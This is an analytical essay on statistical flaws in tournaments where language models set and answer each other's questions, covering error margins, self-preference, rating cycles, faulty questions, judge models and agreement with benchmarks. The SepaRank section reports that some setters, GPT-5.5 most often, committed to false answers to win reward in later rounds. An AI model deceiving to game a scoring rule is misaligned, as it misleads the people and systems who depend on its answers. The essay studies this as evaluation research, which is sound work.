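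That threshold is too low for scores of this precision. If the scores of two equally good models each have a standard error of 0.05, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.05 × √2, or about 0.07. The scores will then differ by at least 0.05, and so produce a winner, about 48 per cent of the time. A model that is truly 0.05 better wins about 50 per cent of comparisons, draws 42 per cent and loses 8 per cent.

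False wins favour neither model and mostly cancel out over many questions. But TrueSkill uses only who won, so a lead of 0.06, which may be luck, counts as much as a lead of 0.9. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) measured the effect of ignoring the size of the lead in a voting arena. They used language models to score pairs of chatbot replies, and compared the resulting ratings of 55 chatbots with ratings from human votes. When they used only wins, draws and losses, the order was nearly right, but the ratings were off by 27.5 to 63.4 points on average, depending on the judge. When they replaced each result with a probability that rises with the score difference, the ratings came within 17.9 points of the human ones on average.

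SKATE could make a similar change by fitting the p(correct) values directly, as long as the fit counts a question asked 100 times as one question. If it keeps wins and draws, a threshold of about 0.14 would limit false winners to 5 per cent. A threshold of 0.05 would require about 770 attempts on a question of medium difficulty, instead of 100, to achieve the same limit.

### Stopping after a lucky start

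The program asks its questions in batches and checks the standard error after each batch to decide whether to stop. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of right answers so far and N is the number of attempts. If every answer in the first batch is right, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, however small the batch, so the program stops and records a perfect score with no apparent error. The standard error is also zero if every answer is wrong, and the program then stops with a score of zero.

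The batch size can be changed. With a batch of ten, a model with a true accuracy of 0.8 would stop at a recorded accuracy of 1.0 about 11 per cent of the time, and a model with a true accuracy of 0.9 would do so 35 per cent of the time. A model that guesses among the four options would be recorded at zero about 6 per cent of the time. If two models both have a true accuracy of 0.8, there is a 19 per cent chance that exactly one of them stops at 1.0, and that model would then usually win the question clearly.

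A minimum number of attempts would largely solve the problem. Another standard correction is to add two imaginary right answers and two wrong ones before calculating the standard error. Ten out of ten then counts as twelve out of fourteen, with a standard error of 0.09, so the program continues. It would stop after thirty right answers in a row, which a model with a true accuracy of 0.8 achieves about once in 800 tries. However, very easy questions, which provide the least information for the ranking, would take three times as many attempts.

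### One unlucky score, five losses

Six scores on one question give 15 pairwise results, so a full game of up to 300 questions could produce 4,500. TrueSkill updates its ratings after each result. Suppose all six models are equally good, but one has an unlucky run and scores too low. It loses to all five others, and TrueSkill counts five defeats although only one score was wrong.

If the random error in each score has variance v, the difference between two scores has variance 2v. If a model's five differences were independent, their average would have variance 2v/5, or 0.4v. But the model's own score is part of all five, so its error doesn't average out, and the true variance is v + v/5, or 1.2v. This is three times as large, so the true standard error is about 1.7 times what the independent calculation gives.

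The remedy is to treat each question, with all six of its scores, as one unit of evidence. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in testing how well 21 language models judge conversations. Each item is a pair of conversations, one of which contains a single planted flaw. The paper's error margins are calculated with all the verdicts on the same pair grouped together, because a confusing pair can mislead many judges at once.

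### Many questions from few setters

Questions by the same setter also resemble each other, as Fior's thirty problems did. If a setter likes recursive functions, a solver that handles recursion badly will lose on many of its questions. Survey statisticians have a formula for this:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of questions, m is the number per setter, and r is the correlation between results on two questions by the same setter. The four weaker models in SKATE could write 50 questions each. If r were 0.1, their 200 questions would be worth about 34 independent ones. If each model wrote 1,000, the total would still be worth fewer than 40. In MathDuels, where 19 entries wrote 30 problems each, the same r would make the 570 problems worth about 146. The 0.1 is only an illustration, but for any r above zero, the number of setters limits how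 much evidence more questions can add.

The usual way to include this in an error margin is the bootstrap, which imitates new tournaments by drawing random samples from the old one. To resample by setter:

1. Draw as many setters as the tournament had, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the questions of each setter drawn, counting them twice if the setter appears twice.
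3. Fit the solvers' ratings again.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of each model's ratings.

Resampling setters with replacement works poorly when there are very few of them. Four setters allow only 35 different samples, and the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow. In a tournament as small as SKATE, removing one setter's questions at a time and reporting whether the ranking changes is more informative.

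### What the published intervals cover

Xu and colleagues used 10,000 bootstrap samples for MathDuels. They resampled problems within each setter, so every sample included all 19 setters. Their intervals show how much the ratings might change if the same setters had written other problems. That suits the setting ratings, because a setter's rating has to come from its own problems. But the intervals for the solving ratings leave out the uncertainty about which setters happened to take part.

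Even these intervals leave much of the order uncertain. The table shows some of the overall ratings and the ranks each model could have if the true ratings lay anywhere within the intervals.

| Model in MathDuels | Overall rating | 95% interval | Possible places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1919 | 1856–2000 | 1–2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1870 | 1798–1975 | 1–3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1737 | 1675–1807 | 2–6 |
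| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1675 | 1622–1740 | 3–8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1548 | 1496–1606 | 6–12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low effort | 1245 | 1178–1303 | 16–19 |

On average, a model's possible places span about five positions. Xu and colleagues call the top two an unambiguous cluster, which is slightly too strong because GPT-5.2 could also be second.

For The Token Games, Henniger and Poesia resampled individual duels. In their samples, GPT-5.4 came first and GPT-5.5 second 97 per cent of the time, but the same three models filled the top three places only 61 per cent of the time. Resampling individual duels treats the six duels between the same two entries as independent, although a weakness that decides one duel may decide all six. Resampling whole pairs of entries would allow for that.

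The intervals for individual ratings can also make a ranking look less certain than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5's rating is fixed at 1000, so its interval has no width, and uncertainty about its strength widens the other models' intervals instead. GPT-5.5's interval runs from 1360 to 1565 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 1252 to 1439. These overlap by 79 points, yet GPT-5.5 finished ahead in at least 97 per cent of the samples. To judge which of two models is better, readers need an interval for the difference between their ratings.

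### What repeat runs can show

The Token Games also tests repeatability directly, because it ran every pairing three times with the same model opening. In 61 per cent of the 306 pairings, all three duels had the same outcome. In 17.6 per cent, each side won at least once. The rest mixed draws with wins for one side. Three tosses of a fair coin all match 25 per cent of the time, so the duels are much more repeatable than chance.

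Lopsided pairings account for part of the share of identical outcomes. GPT-4o's outcomes were identical in 97 per cent of its pairings because it nearly always lost. Without pairings involving GPT-4o or Qwen3-Coder, the two weakest models, the share falls to about 52 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.20, both near the middle of the table, had at least one reversal in about a third of their pairings.

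A full run is much steadier than a single duel because each model plays 34 duels and much of the luck cancels out. The three runs produced similar rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

Repeat runs cannot reveal an error that occurs in all of them. The three runs had the same models, instructions and scoring rules, so if the rules reward puzzles with hidden secrets, they do so every time. Kargi and Salinas make the same point about the bootstrap. In their data, all eight judges tended to rate strong chatbots too high and weak ones too low compared with human votes, and resampling the same judge's verdicts could not remove the pattern. To find such errors, organisers have to change something between runs, such as the wording of the instructions or which models set the challenges.

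### Do setters favour themselves?

**Self-preference** is a setter's tendency to write questions that it answers better than its rivals do. In SKATE it can affect the ranking directly, because models also answer their own questions. In the full game, about a sixth of the questions each model answers are its own.

Gould and colleagues compared each model's average p(correct) with that of the others, separately for each setter's questions. Across all the questions, models did not consistently do best on their own. When the researchers kept only questions on which the setter itself scored above 0.55, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Sonnet 4 each had their largest lead on their own questions, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 came close. Claude Haiku 3.5 had no questions left. Gould and colleagues conclude that all the models can write questions that favour themselves.

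The filter could produce this result even if no model had any such ability. Suppose two equally good models each know the answers to a random half of a large set of questions. If one model is the setter and the filter keeps only the questions the setter can answer, the setter scores 100 per cent and its rival 50.

A fairer test would apply the same filter to a rival, keeping the Sonnet 4 questions that GPT-4o answers well and measuring GPT-4o's lead on them. If, after allowing for Sonnet 4's greater overall ability, that lead is as large as Sonnet 4's lead on the questions it answers well itself, the filter explains the result. The filtered figures are still relevant to tournaments that require setters to solve their own challenges, because setters would have the advantage there whatever its cause.

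The simplest correction is to leave a setter's own questions out of its score as a solver, as MathDuels and The Token Games do. Tang and colleagues show how much a model's rank can change when a test lacks this safeguard. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations in their main test and ranked second of the 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Both models moved in the direction that self-preference would produce, but chance may have affected the size of the shifts because the second test used only 107 pairs of conversations, compared with 652 in the main one.

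Excluding a model's own questions still leaves questions set by other models from the same laboratory. Four of SKATE's six models come from Anthropic, so if models find questions from their own laboratory easier, most of the Claude models' results would benefit. Henniger and Poesia tested for this in The Token Games, using a statistical model that allowed for the strength of each setter and solver. A solver's chance of success was only 0.5 percentage points higher when the setter came from the same laboratory. When they shuffled the laboratory labels at random, an effect at least that large appeared 87 per cent of the time, so the difference is consistent with chance.

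This is good evidence against a large effect in programming puzzles. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because only 23 of the 153 pairs of entries share a laboratory, and 20 of those are from OpenAI or Anthropic. The result is also consistent with that of Tang and colleagues, since a model may have an advantage on its own questions that other models from the same laboratory lack.

### Cycles and copies

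A single rating per model cannot describe three models that beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time. Each model wins half its games overall, so a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest for every pair, although one model in each pair wins 70 per cent of the time.

An exact copy of C would play evenly against C and get the same results as C against the others. If the copy joins the tournament and all four play each other equally often, their expected results are as follows.

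| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Average | Rating relative to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 30% | 43% | −35 |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 70% | 57% | +35 |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copy of C | 70% | 30% | 50% | – | 50% | 0 |

B ranks first because it now has two opponents that it usually beats. It leads A by 70 points, although A beats it 70 per cent of the time. With ten versions of C in the pool, the lead would grow to about 218 points. Playing more games would narrow the intervals around these ratings without changing the order, so the ranking would look increasingly certain even though it depends on which models entered.

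Duels could produce such a cycle if A sets ciphers that B cannot crack, B sets geometry problems that C cannot solve, and C sets problems of some other kind that A cannot solve. SKATE's scoring can produce one even though all models answer the same questions. Suppose that on three questions A scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, B scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, and C scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two of the three questions, although all three have the same average. Ranking models by their average scores on shared questions avoids cycles, but adding a copy of a model can still change the ranking, because two similar setters give double weight to the topics they tend to set.

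Near-copies are common in practice. Two models in The Token Games and four in MathDuels take part at two levels of reasoning effort. Neither tournament's published ratings show whether cycles occur. To check, organisers can compare the predicted and actual results for each pair. If A keeps beating B despite being predicted to lose, a single scale does not capture how the two compare.

Using the same opponent for every model doesn't solve the problem because, as Kargi and Salinas note, a different opponent can produce a different ranking when preferences are circular. A simple remedy for copies is to give each family of models the weight of one entry. In the example, C and its copy would share a single vote, and A, B and C would be equal again.

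Game theory can set the weights without anyone deciding by hand which models are copies. The method finds a mixture of opponents that no model beats more than half the time, and rates every model against that mixture. In the example, A and B would each get a third of the weight, and C and its copy would share the remaining third. Every model would then score 50 per cent, however many copies of C took part. But if one model beats every other, the mixture consists of that model alone, and games among the rest don't affect the ratings. Small errors in the results can also change the weights a lot when models are closely matched. A leaderboard could therefore use this method as a check alongside its ordinary ratings.

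### Faulty questions gather among the hardest

No solver can answer a question that has no answer, so a fitted model rates it as very difficult. If 5 of 100 questions have no answer and another 5 are sound but too hard for every solver, then half of the ten questions rated hardest are faulty.

Tang and colleagues found this pattern when they checked 120 of their 703 informative pairs of conversations by hand. Seventeen were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, mostly among the most difficult pairs. They also trained a small model on equal numbers of pairs from different levels of difficulty. It scored less than half as high when trained on pairs from the hardest fifth as when trained on pairs from the easiest three-fifths. This is weaker evidence of faults, because very hard examples may be poor training material for a small model even when they are correct.

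In MathDuels, the referee reviews only problems that at least one solver got wrong, and it excluded 11 of about 350, or 3 per cent. A faulty problem on which every solver repeats the setter's mistake would escape review but do little harm, because all the solvers get the same credit. A faulty problem that passes review matters more. If its estimated difficulty is 1,000 points above its setter's average, it raises the setter's average over 30 problems by about 33 points and the overall rating by about 17, which is more than the two-point gap between fourth and fifth place.

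One remedy is to check whether the ranking changes without the suspect questions. The Token Games had about 480 valid puzzles that the opponent failed to solve and the setter also failed to solve when it tried later. Each has a working solution, but some may depend on secrets that no solver could recover. The table shows what happens to the six most successful setters if these puzzles count as draws.

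| Setter | Puzzles nobody solved | Rounds won as setter | Rounds won without those puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99 | 60.4% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 38.2% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 | 33.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74 | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 55 | 18.6% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 | 16.9% | 13.0% |

Without these puzzles, the first four setters keep their places and the last two swap. GPT-5.4 still ranks first, but its lead over GPT-5.5 shrinks from 22 percentage points to 11. The test is deliberately harsh, since it also removes puzzles that were fair but very difficult.

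Tang and colleagues drop the hardest 5 per cent of their pairs. This barely changes the ranking of judges, with a rank correlation of at least 0.997. But 23 of the 34 dropped pairs involved the same flaw, a chatbot that answers an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant. Cutting by difficulty can therefore remove much of one topic, including sound questions that might have separated the best models. Checking the hardest questions by hand is slower but avoids this. Checking a random sample also helps estimate the overall fault rate, but the sample needs to be fairly large. If people check 60 questions and find no faults, the true rate could still be about 5 per cent.

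### The questions that are missing

Removing invalid questions also changes what the tournament measures, because setters fail more often on some kinds of question than on others. Tang and colleagues generated 1,200 pairs of conversations and kept 652 after their checks. Poor organisation was the planted flaw in 14.5 per cent of the original pairs but only 4.6 per cent of the final ones. This flaw was hard to make noticeable without making it obvious, so a judge that is good at spotting it gets little credit.

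In The Token Games, the share of puzzles lost as invalid depends on the solver. Every model faced 714 proposals from its opponents, of which 86 per cent were valid when GPT-4o was the solver and only 64 per cent when GPT-5.4 was. If each setter had failed equally often against every opponent, the figures would have been about 75 and 71 per cent. Setters probably attempt harder puzzles when a strong opponent keeps solving them, and so make more mistakes.

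GPT-5.4's success rate of 98.9 per cent therefore covers only the puzzles that its opponents set correctly. Their failed attempts may have included ideas that would have been difficult for it, but it was never given those puzzles to solve. One published measure counts them as successes for the solver anyway, which raises GPT-5.4's rate to 99.3 per cent.

A similar imbalance affects SKATE. A setter that fails three times to produce a valid and sufficiently new question contributes nothing in that round, so the final set contains more questions from the setters that fail least. Organisers can correct for unequal numbers by giving every setter the same total weight, but this doesn't recover the missing types of question. To keep more of the ambitious questions in the tournament, the program could return a failed proposal with the error message and let the setter repair it.

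## What can replace a program when none can check the answer?

Much reasoning cannot be checked automatically. In a tournament run by Marro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 set a three-part question about a map that stretches the surface of a doughnut and wraps it back onto itself. The solver had to prove that the map preserves area, prove that repeating it eventually spreads any region evenly over the surface, and calculate a quantity called its entropy. A program can check the entropy, about 0.962, but not the two proofs as written. Lean could check them only after someone translated them into its language, and Marro and colleagues point out that the translation often takes more effort than the proof.

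### The trouble with judge models

Another language model can read a proof and give a verdict, but it may be weaker than the models it judges, and its biases do not average out over many questions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) derives a limit for a single judge that scores answers. As the number of questions grows, the reliability of the scores approaches

V / (V + J),

where V is the variance due to real differences between the systems and J is the variance due to the judge's particular liking for some of them. If V and J are equal, reliability cannot rise above 0.5, however many questions the judge marks.

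Asking the judge which of two answers is better, instead of for a score, makes J very small. In a test with 11 systems, this raised the limit to 0.986. But the judge favoured the answer it saw first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer was shown first than when it was shown second, a larger difference than the median win-rate gain claimed in published papers. Showing every pair in both orders balances this out. Systems of similar strength are harder to separate. Among ten current frontier models, real differences accounted for only 1.9 to 4.2 per cent of the variance on three of the four question sets. Choosing questions on which the systems differ more can help. In a pilot, this raised the variance due to real differences roughly a hundredfold.

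A panel of judges reduces the effect of each member's quirks, but the members can still make the same mistake. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, therefore requires separate validation by people and does not accept agreement among the judges as a substitute.

### An answer stands until a rival finds an error

Marro and colleagues give the judges a smaller task than certifying that an answer is right. In their method, critique-resilient benchmarking, an answer counts as correct unless a rival model points to a specific fault that a checker with limited time can confirm. The rival must supply a witness, meaning evidence such as a counterexample or a wrong step in the algebra, that the checker can assess from a short extract of the answer.

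In one of their cases, a solver correctly described when a certain sum of squares converges, but called the associated quantity the trace norm. The critic replied that it was the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and that the trace norm adds absolute values instead of squares. A checker can settle this by looking up two definitions, without following the rest of the answer.

Critics can make three kinds of claim. An incorrectness claim identifies an error in the answer. An ill-posedness claim identifies a fault in the question, for example two readings that lead to different answers. An obscurity claim identifies a gap, such as a major step without justification, that prevents anyone from checking the answer in reasonable time. If an obscurity claim is upheld, the solver loses the point even if the answer's conclusion is true, so the ratings partly measure how clearly a model explains its answers.

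Questions are checked the same way before they enter the tournament. The setter submits each question with a full answer, every other model may make claims against either one, and a single upheld claim removes the question. Each setter had up to five attempts at a valid question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The four strongest models succeeded in all 44, GPT-4o in 37, Llama 4 Maverick in 35, Phi-4 in 15 and GPT-3.5 in 8. This produced 271 questions, about two-thirds of them from the four strongest setters.

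Each of the seven other models then answered each question. If a model produced no answer, the setter won. Otherwise the setter either accepted the answer, which gave the solver the win, or criticised it. The two could debate a criticism for up to five turns each, after which the six models not involved voted on it. A unanimous vote was final. Otherwise the claim went to people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science, who read it along with the witness and the debate. They could use any tool, including language models, and skip questions outside their expertise. A second person reviewed verdicts given with low confidence, and a third broke ties.

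The norm case went to people because one judge, GPT-3.5, voted for the solver, even though it wrote in its explanation that the criticism was valid. Five other judges upheld the criticism, and the solver had already conceded it.

### Few results reached a person

The table shows how the 1,897 results came about. The published counts add up to two more than that total.

| What happened to the answer | Results |
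|---|---|
| The solver gave none | 78 |
| The setter accepted it | 1,201 |
| The setter criticised it and all judges agreed with the setter | 566 |
| The setter criticised it and all judges agreed with the solver | 10 |
| The judges disagreed and people decided | 44 |

Solvers won in 1,226 of the results and setters in 671. The ratings were in the order most people would expect. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were grouped at the top, followed by Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 last.

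Marro and colleagues tested whether the final adjudicators need to be as capable as the contestants by replacing the human adjudicators with each of the eight models in turn. The ranking of setters never changed. The ranking of solvers stayed the same with some models as adjudicator, including GPT-3.5, and with the others two neighbours swapped places (a rank correlation of 0.976 with the original).

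This is weak evidence that poor mathematicians make good adjudicators. People decided only 44 of the 1,897 results, so an adjudicator that tossed a coin would have changed about 22 of them. People also ruled on 17 claims about the questions, each of which could add or remove up to seven results, but even then they controlled less than a tenth of the total. The ranking was stable mainly because the panel had already settled nearly everything. According to the summary on Marro and colleagues' conference page, rankings are stable "even when the human judges are weaker than the systems being judged", but the weaker adjudicators in the experiment were models, not people. A more demanding test would be to give one weak model all 620 or so disputed claims, mixed with an equal number of false ones, and count its mistakes.

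In another analysis, Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4, which is stronger than all eight contestants, as a stand-in for the truth. GPT-5.4 judged that GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7 per cent of questions correctly, but it agreed with 95.3 per cent of GPT-3.5's critiques. Across all eight models, agreement on critiques ranged from 88 to 96 per cent. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them.

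The conclusion may be too broad. The published results also include an F1 score for each model, a measure of agreement that ignores cases where both verdicts are negative. If there are no such cases, an agreement rate of a produces an F1 score of 2a/(1 + a). This formula matches GPT-3.5's published score of 0.976 exactly and the other seven models' scores to within about 0.001. So the comparison contained almost no cases where both verdicts were negative, presumably because it mostly covered critiques that alleged an error. If so, it shows that the alleged errors were usually real, but not how many errors the critics missed.

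### What survival leaves open

An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. Only the setter examines a solver's answer, and if the setter accepts it, as happened 1,201 times, no other model looks at it. The setter has a reason to look hard, since a successful criticism wins the point and a failed one leaves it no worse off than accepting the answer. But a weak setter can overlook a mistake that a stronger model would have caught, and the results cannot show whether a question was easy or its setter was a poor critic. Marro and colleagues therefore give each model one combined strength for setting and criticising.

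Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing surviving answers to the same question, since two answers that contradict each other can't both be right. GPT-5.4 found a contradiction in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.2 per cent. The rate was between 14 and 19 per cent for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4 per cent for pairs from the four strongest models. They take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will go undetected as models improve. The result is encouraging, but contradictions reveal only a minimum number of errors, because two strong models that make the same mistake will agree.

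Overall, the method seems to have accepted about the right number of answers. Averaged over the eight models, GPT-5.4 judged 65 per cent of answers correct, and the solver won 65 per cent of the time. However, wrong answers that were accepted and right answers that were rejected could cancel out in these totals, and GPT-5.4, as a language model, can also misjudge answers.

Stronger critics may later refute an answer that stands today. Marro and colleagues count this as an advantage, because new critics can attack the old questions and answers, and researchers can then refit the ratings without writing a new exam. But it also makes a published rating provisional, unlike a score against a correct answer key.

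### Scoring disagreement instead of correctness

*Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale* (Han, Moschopoulos et al., 2026) describes SepaRank, a game with no judges. A setter asks a yes-or-no question and secretly commits to one of the answers. Several solvers then state the probability that the committed answer is yes. The setter scores higher the further apart these probabilities are. Each solver's penalty is the Brier loss, the squared difference between its stated probability and the committed answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0.

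According to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, an outside summary of the paper, the setter's reward is four times the variance of the solvers' probabilities, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If five solvers give the probabilities below, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 0.112, so the setter earns 0.448.

| Solver | Stated probability of yes | Loss if the committed answer is yes | Loss if it is no |
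|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The setter earns 0.448 whichever answer it committed to, and whichever answer is true. Only the solvers' losses depend on the commitment.

Solvers do best by reporting the probability they assign to yes. If a solver assigns yes a probability of q but reports p, its expected loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. A solver with no evidence either way can always report 0.5 and lose exactly 0.25.

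This rule is meant to ensure that puzzles with hidden secrets earn nothing. If a setter asks which of two numbers it has secretly picked, every sensible solver says 0.5, so the variance and the setter's score are both zero. GPT-5.4 nano answered 0.5 when a setter asked whether the thousandth decimal digit of π is odd. The rule fails if some solvers are overconfident. If four say 0.5 and one says 0.9 for no good reason, the setter earns about 0.10 from a question nobody could answer. GPT-4o mini was such a solver. It remained confident while being on the wrong side 40 per cent of the time, and its average loss of 0.388 was worse than if it had always said 0.5.

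A setter can also increase the spread by combining small questions. Suppose a strong solver is 95 per cent sure of each of ten true statements and a weaker one is 80 per cent sure. If the setter asks whether all ten are true, and the solvers treat the statements as independent, their probabilities fall to about 0.60 and 0.11, and the gap between them grows from 0.15 to 0.49. Han and colleagues think this may be a legitimate way to write a harder question, since getting all ten parts right takes more knowledge or reasoning.

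### False commitments

Han and colleagues tested 11 models from five providers in ten games of 20 rounds, running them all at their lowest reasoning setting and without tools to save money. In each round, every model set one question for five of the others. In one version, the setter wrote a question in ordinary language, such as whether Windsor in Ontario lies further south than Detroit. In the other, it wrote a short Python program that returns 0 or 1 and committed to one of those values as the answer. The researchers ran these programs, so they knew when a committed answer was false, but they still scored solvers against it.

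GPT-5.5 came first in both versions. With programs it was clearly ahead of GPT-5.4, which was clearly ahead of Qwen 3.7 Max in third. With ordinary questions the first two were too close to separate. Kimi K2.7 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did badly, probably because of the low reasoning setting, since both improved in a later run with reasoning switched on.

In 87 per cent of cases, setters committed to the value their program actually returned. But false commitments earned 2.4 times as much reward as true ones. GPT-5.5, the winner, was also the least honest setter, and *measuring intelligence beyond human* puts its share of false commitments at 41 per cent. It reused the same type of program, sometimes committing to the true value and sometimes to a false one.

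A false commitment cannot raise the setter's reward in the same round, because solvers state their probabilities before they see it. It can raise the reward in later rounds, because all the models see the history of the game. Suppose a setter asks whether 2 + 2 equals 4. If all five solvers answer 0.98, the setter earns nothing. Suppose it then commits to "no" and asks again. If two solvers have noticed and now answer 0.5 while the others stay at 0.98, the setter earns 0.22 from a question that every model can answer. Once all five answer 0.5, the reward returns to zero. Something like this happened in a further run that let models reason and showed them who had set each question. One setter committed to "no" on this same question, and Qwen 3.7 Max answered 0.5 to that setter's later questions.

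The factor of 2.4 probably overstates how much deception helps a setter. Some false commitments must have been mistakes by setters that misread their own programs, and a program that confuses its author is likely to divide the solvers too. GPT-5.5 also made about 80 of the roughly 290 false commitments, if its 41 per cent applies to all 200 of its programs. If it generally writes more divisive programs than other models, that raises the average for false commitments. Comparing true and false commitments by the same model on the same type of program would give a better estimate.

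### Reasoning or predicting rivals?

In SepaRank a solver has to predict what the setter committed to, which is the same as answering the question only if the setter is honest and right. In the run with reasoning, two solvers reasoned well, but about the setter instead of the question. One setter kept asking whether the current year was 2025 and committed to "yes" each time, and it also committed to "yes" when it asked about 2026. Kimi K2.7 concluded that this setter would commit to "yes" on any question about the year, whatever the truth, and answered 1.0. Another setter asked whether the reader's player name was on a list. GPT-5.5 worked out that the setter answered such questions using its own name, saw that this name was missing from the list, and predicted "no".

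Han and colleagues consider this part of what they want to measure, because a model can separate its rivals only if it understands what they know and how they will react. That aim is defensible, but it rewards a different kind of setter from Claude Opus 4.8, which had the third-lowest loss as a solver with programs yet finished fifth overall. Its commitments were true 97.5 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent of its programs contained comments, most of which explained the calculation to the solvers. The solvers' losses, taken separately, better show which model is best at working out what a program does, though they also include losses from trusting a dishonest setter.

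For programs, scoring solvers against the real output is a simple fix, because they would then have no reason to guess whether the setter was lying. Ordinary questions, which are the reason for having the method, have no such output.

Another problem is that the public history lets models copy questions that worked for others. *measuring intelligence beyond human* reports that duplicates rose from 3 per cent of the ordinary questions in the first five rounds to 20 per cent in the last five. A setter can also earn a good reward just by separating the weakest solvers from the rest. To counter this, the organisers draw successful models as solvers more often as the game goes on, so that setters gain more from questions that separate the leaders.

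### What each method assumes, and what it costs

Critique-resilient benchmarking depends on errors specific enough for a rival to point to, critics who can find them and judges who can recognise them. Errors in proofs and programs are usually specific enough, but a dull poem or poor advice may contain no single step that anyone could refute. SepaRank needs no judge, but its solvers have to state sensible probabilities and its setters have to commit to true answers most of the time. Its tasks must also be yes-or-no questions, so a setter could ask whether the entropy of GPT-5.2's map is greater than 1, but the method could not be used to examine a proof.

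SepaRank needs no human work once the rules are written. Marro and colleagues needed about 90 person-hours and spent $3,300 running the models. People ruled on 186 claims, including those from preliminary experiments, at roughly half an hour each. The human work stays this low only because nobody checks unanimous verdicts. People could review a random sample of 60 of the 576 unanimous verdicts on answers in about 30 more hours, which would give a direct estimate of how often the whole panel is wrong.

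The methods also treat a lone dissenter differently. Suppose all the models but one get the same fact wrong, and one of the mistaken models sets a question about it. In SepaRank, the correct model answers 0.05 where the others answer 0.95, so its loss is 0.90 while theirs is almost zero. Under Marro and colleagues' rules, the correct model can dispute the setter's answer before the question is admitted. If the panel accepts its counterexample, or the panel's vote is split and a person then accepts it, the question is dropped and no model gains from the error.

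## Do these rankings measure capability?

A ranking can be repeatable and still reflect something other than capability, such as caution or a preference for ciphers. The usual check is to compare it with rankings from established tests. Four tournament papers make this comparison, and every correlation they report is positive.

### Agreement with established benchmarks

Most of the outside benchmarks use exam-style questions. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, while AIME, BRUMO and HMMT are mathematics competitions. ARC-AGI uses abstract visual puzzles, TextQuests uses text adventure games, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software. The last column of the table shows how high a rank correlation must be to count as significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Two unrelated rankings would produce a value that far from zero less than 5 per cent of the time.

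| Tournament | Outside benchmark | Models | Rank correlation | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKATE | MMLU-Pro | 6 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| SKATE | GPQA Diamond | 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SKATE | Humanity's Last Exam | 5 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| SKATE | BigCodeBench | 5 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| The Token Games | ARC-AGI | 13 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| The Token Games | GPQA Diamond | 17 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| The Token Games | TextQuests | 14 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
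| The Token Games | SWE-Bench Pro | 14 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| The Token Games | Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Critique-resilient benchmarking | AIME 2025 | 8 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Critique-resilient benchmarking | BRUMO 2025 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Critique-resilient benchmarking | HMMT February 2025 | 8 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| SepaRank | GPQA Diamond | 11 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| SepaRank | Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
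| SepaRank | MMLU-Pro | 11 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| SepaRank | AIME | 11 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

In a small pool, only a very high correlation is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, because unrelated rankings often match closely by chance. Six models can finish in 720 different orders. If two rankings are unrelated, all 720 are equally likely, and 24 of them (3.3 per cent) give a correlation of at least 0.886 in either direction. The next possible value is 0.829, and 42 orders (5.8 per cent) give a correlation at least that strong. With five models, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant.

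Only one of SKATE's four correlations passes this test, and it depends on tiny differences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 78.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o both scored 77.9. If those three had ranked in the opposite order, the correlation would have been 0.71.

SKATE's lowest correlation is with a coding benchmark, which is odd for a tournament made up entirely of Python programs. (The paper's table labels this benchmark BigBench Hard but cites BigCodeBench.) Gould and colleagues were also surprised, and reply that SKATE is meant to explore models' uneven abilities, not to imitate any particular benchmark. That aim is reasonable, but no correlation could count against the method if a high one is taken as confirmation and a low one as a sign of originality.

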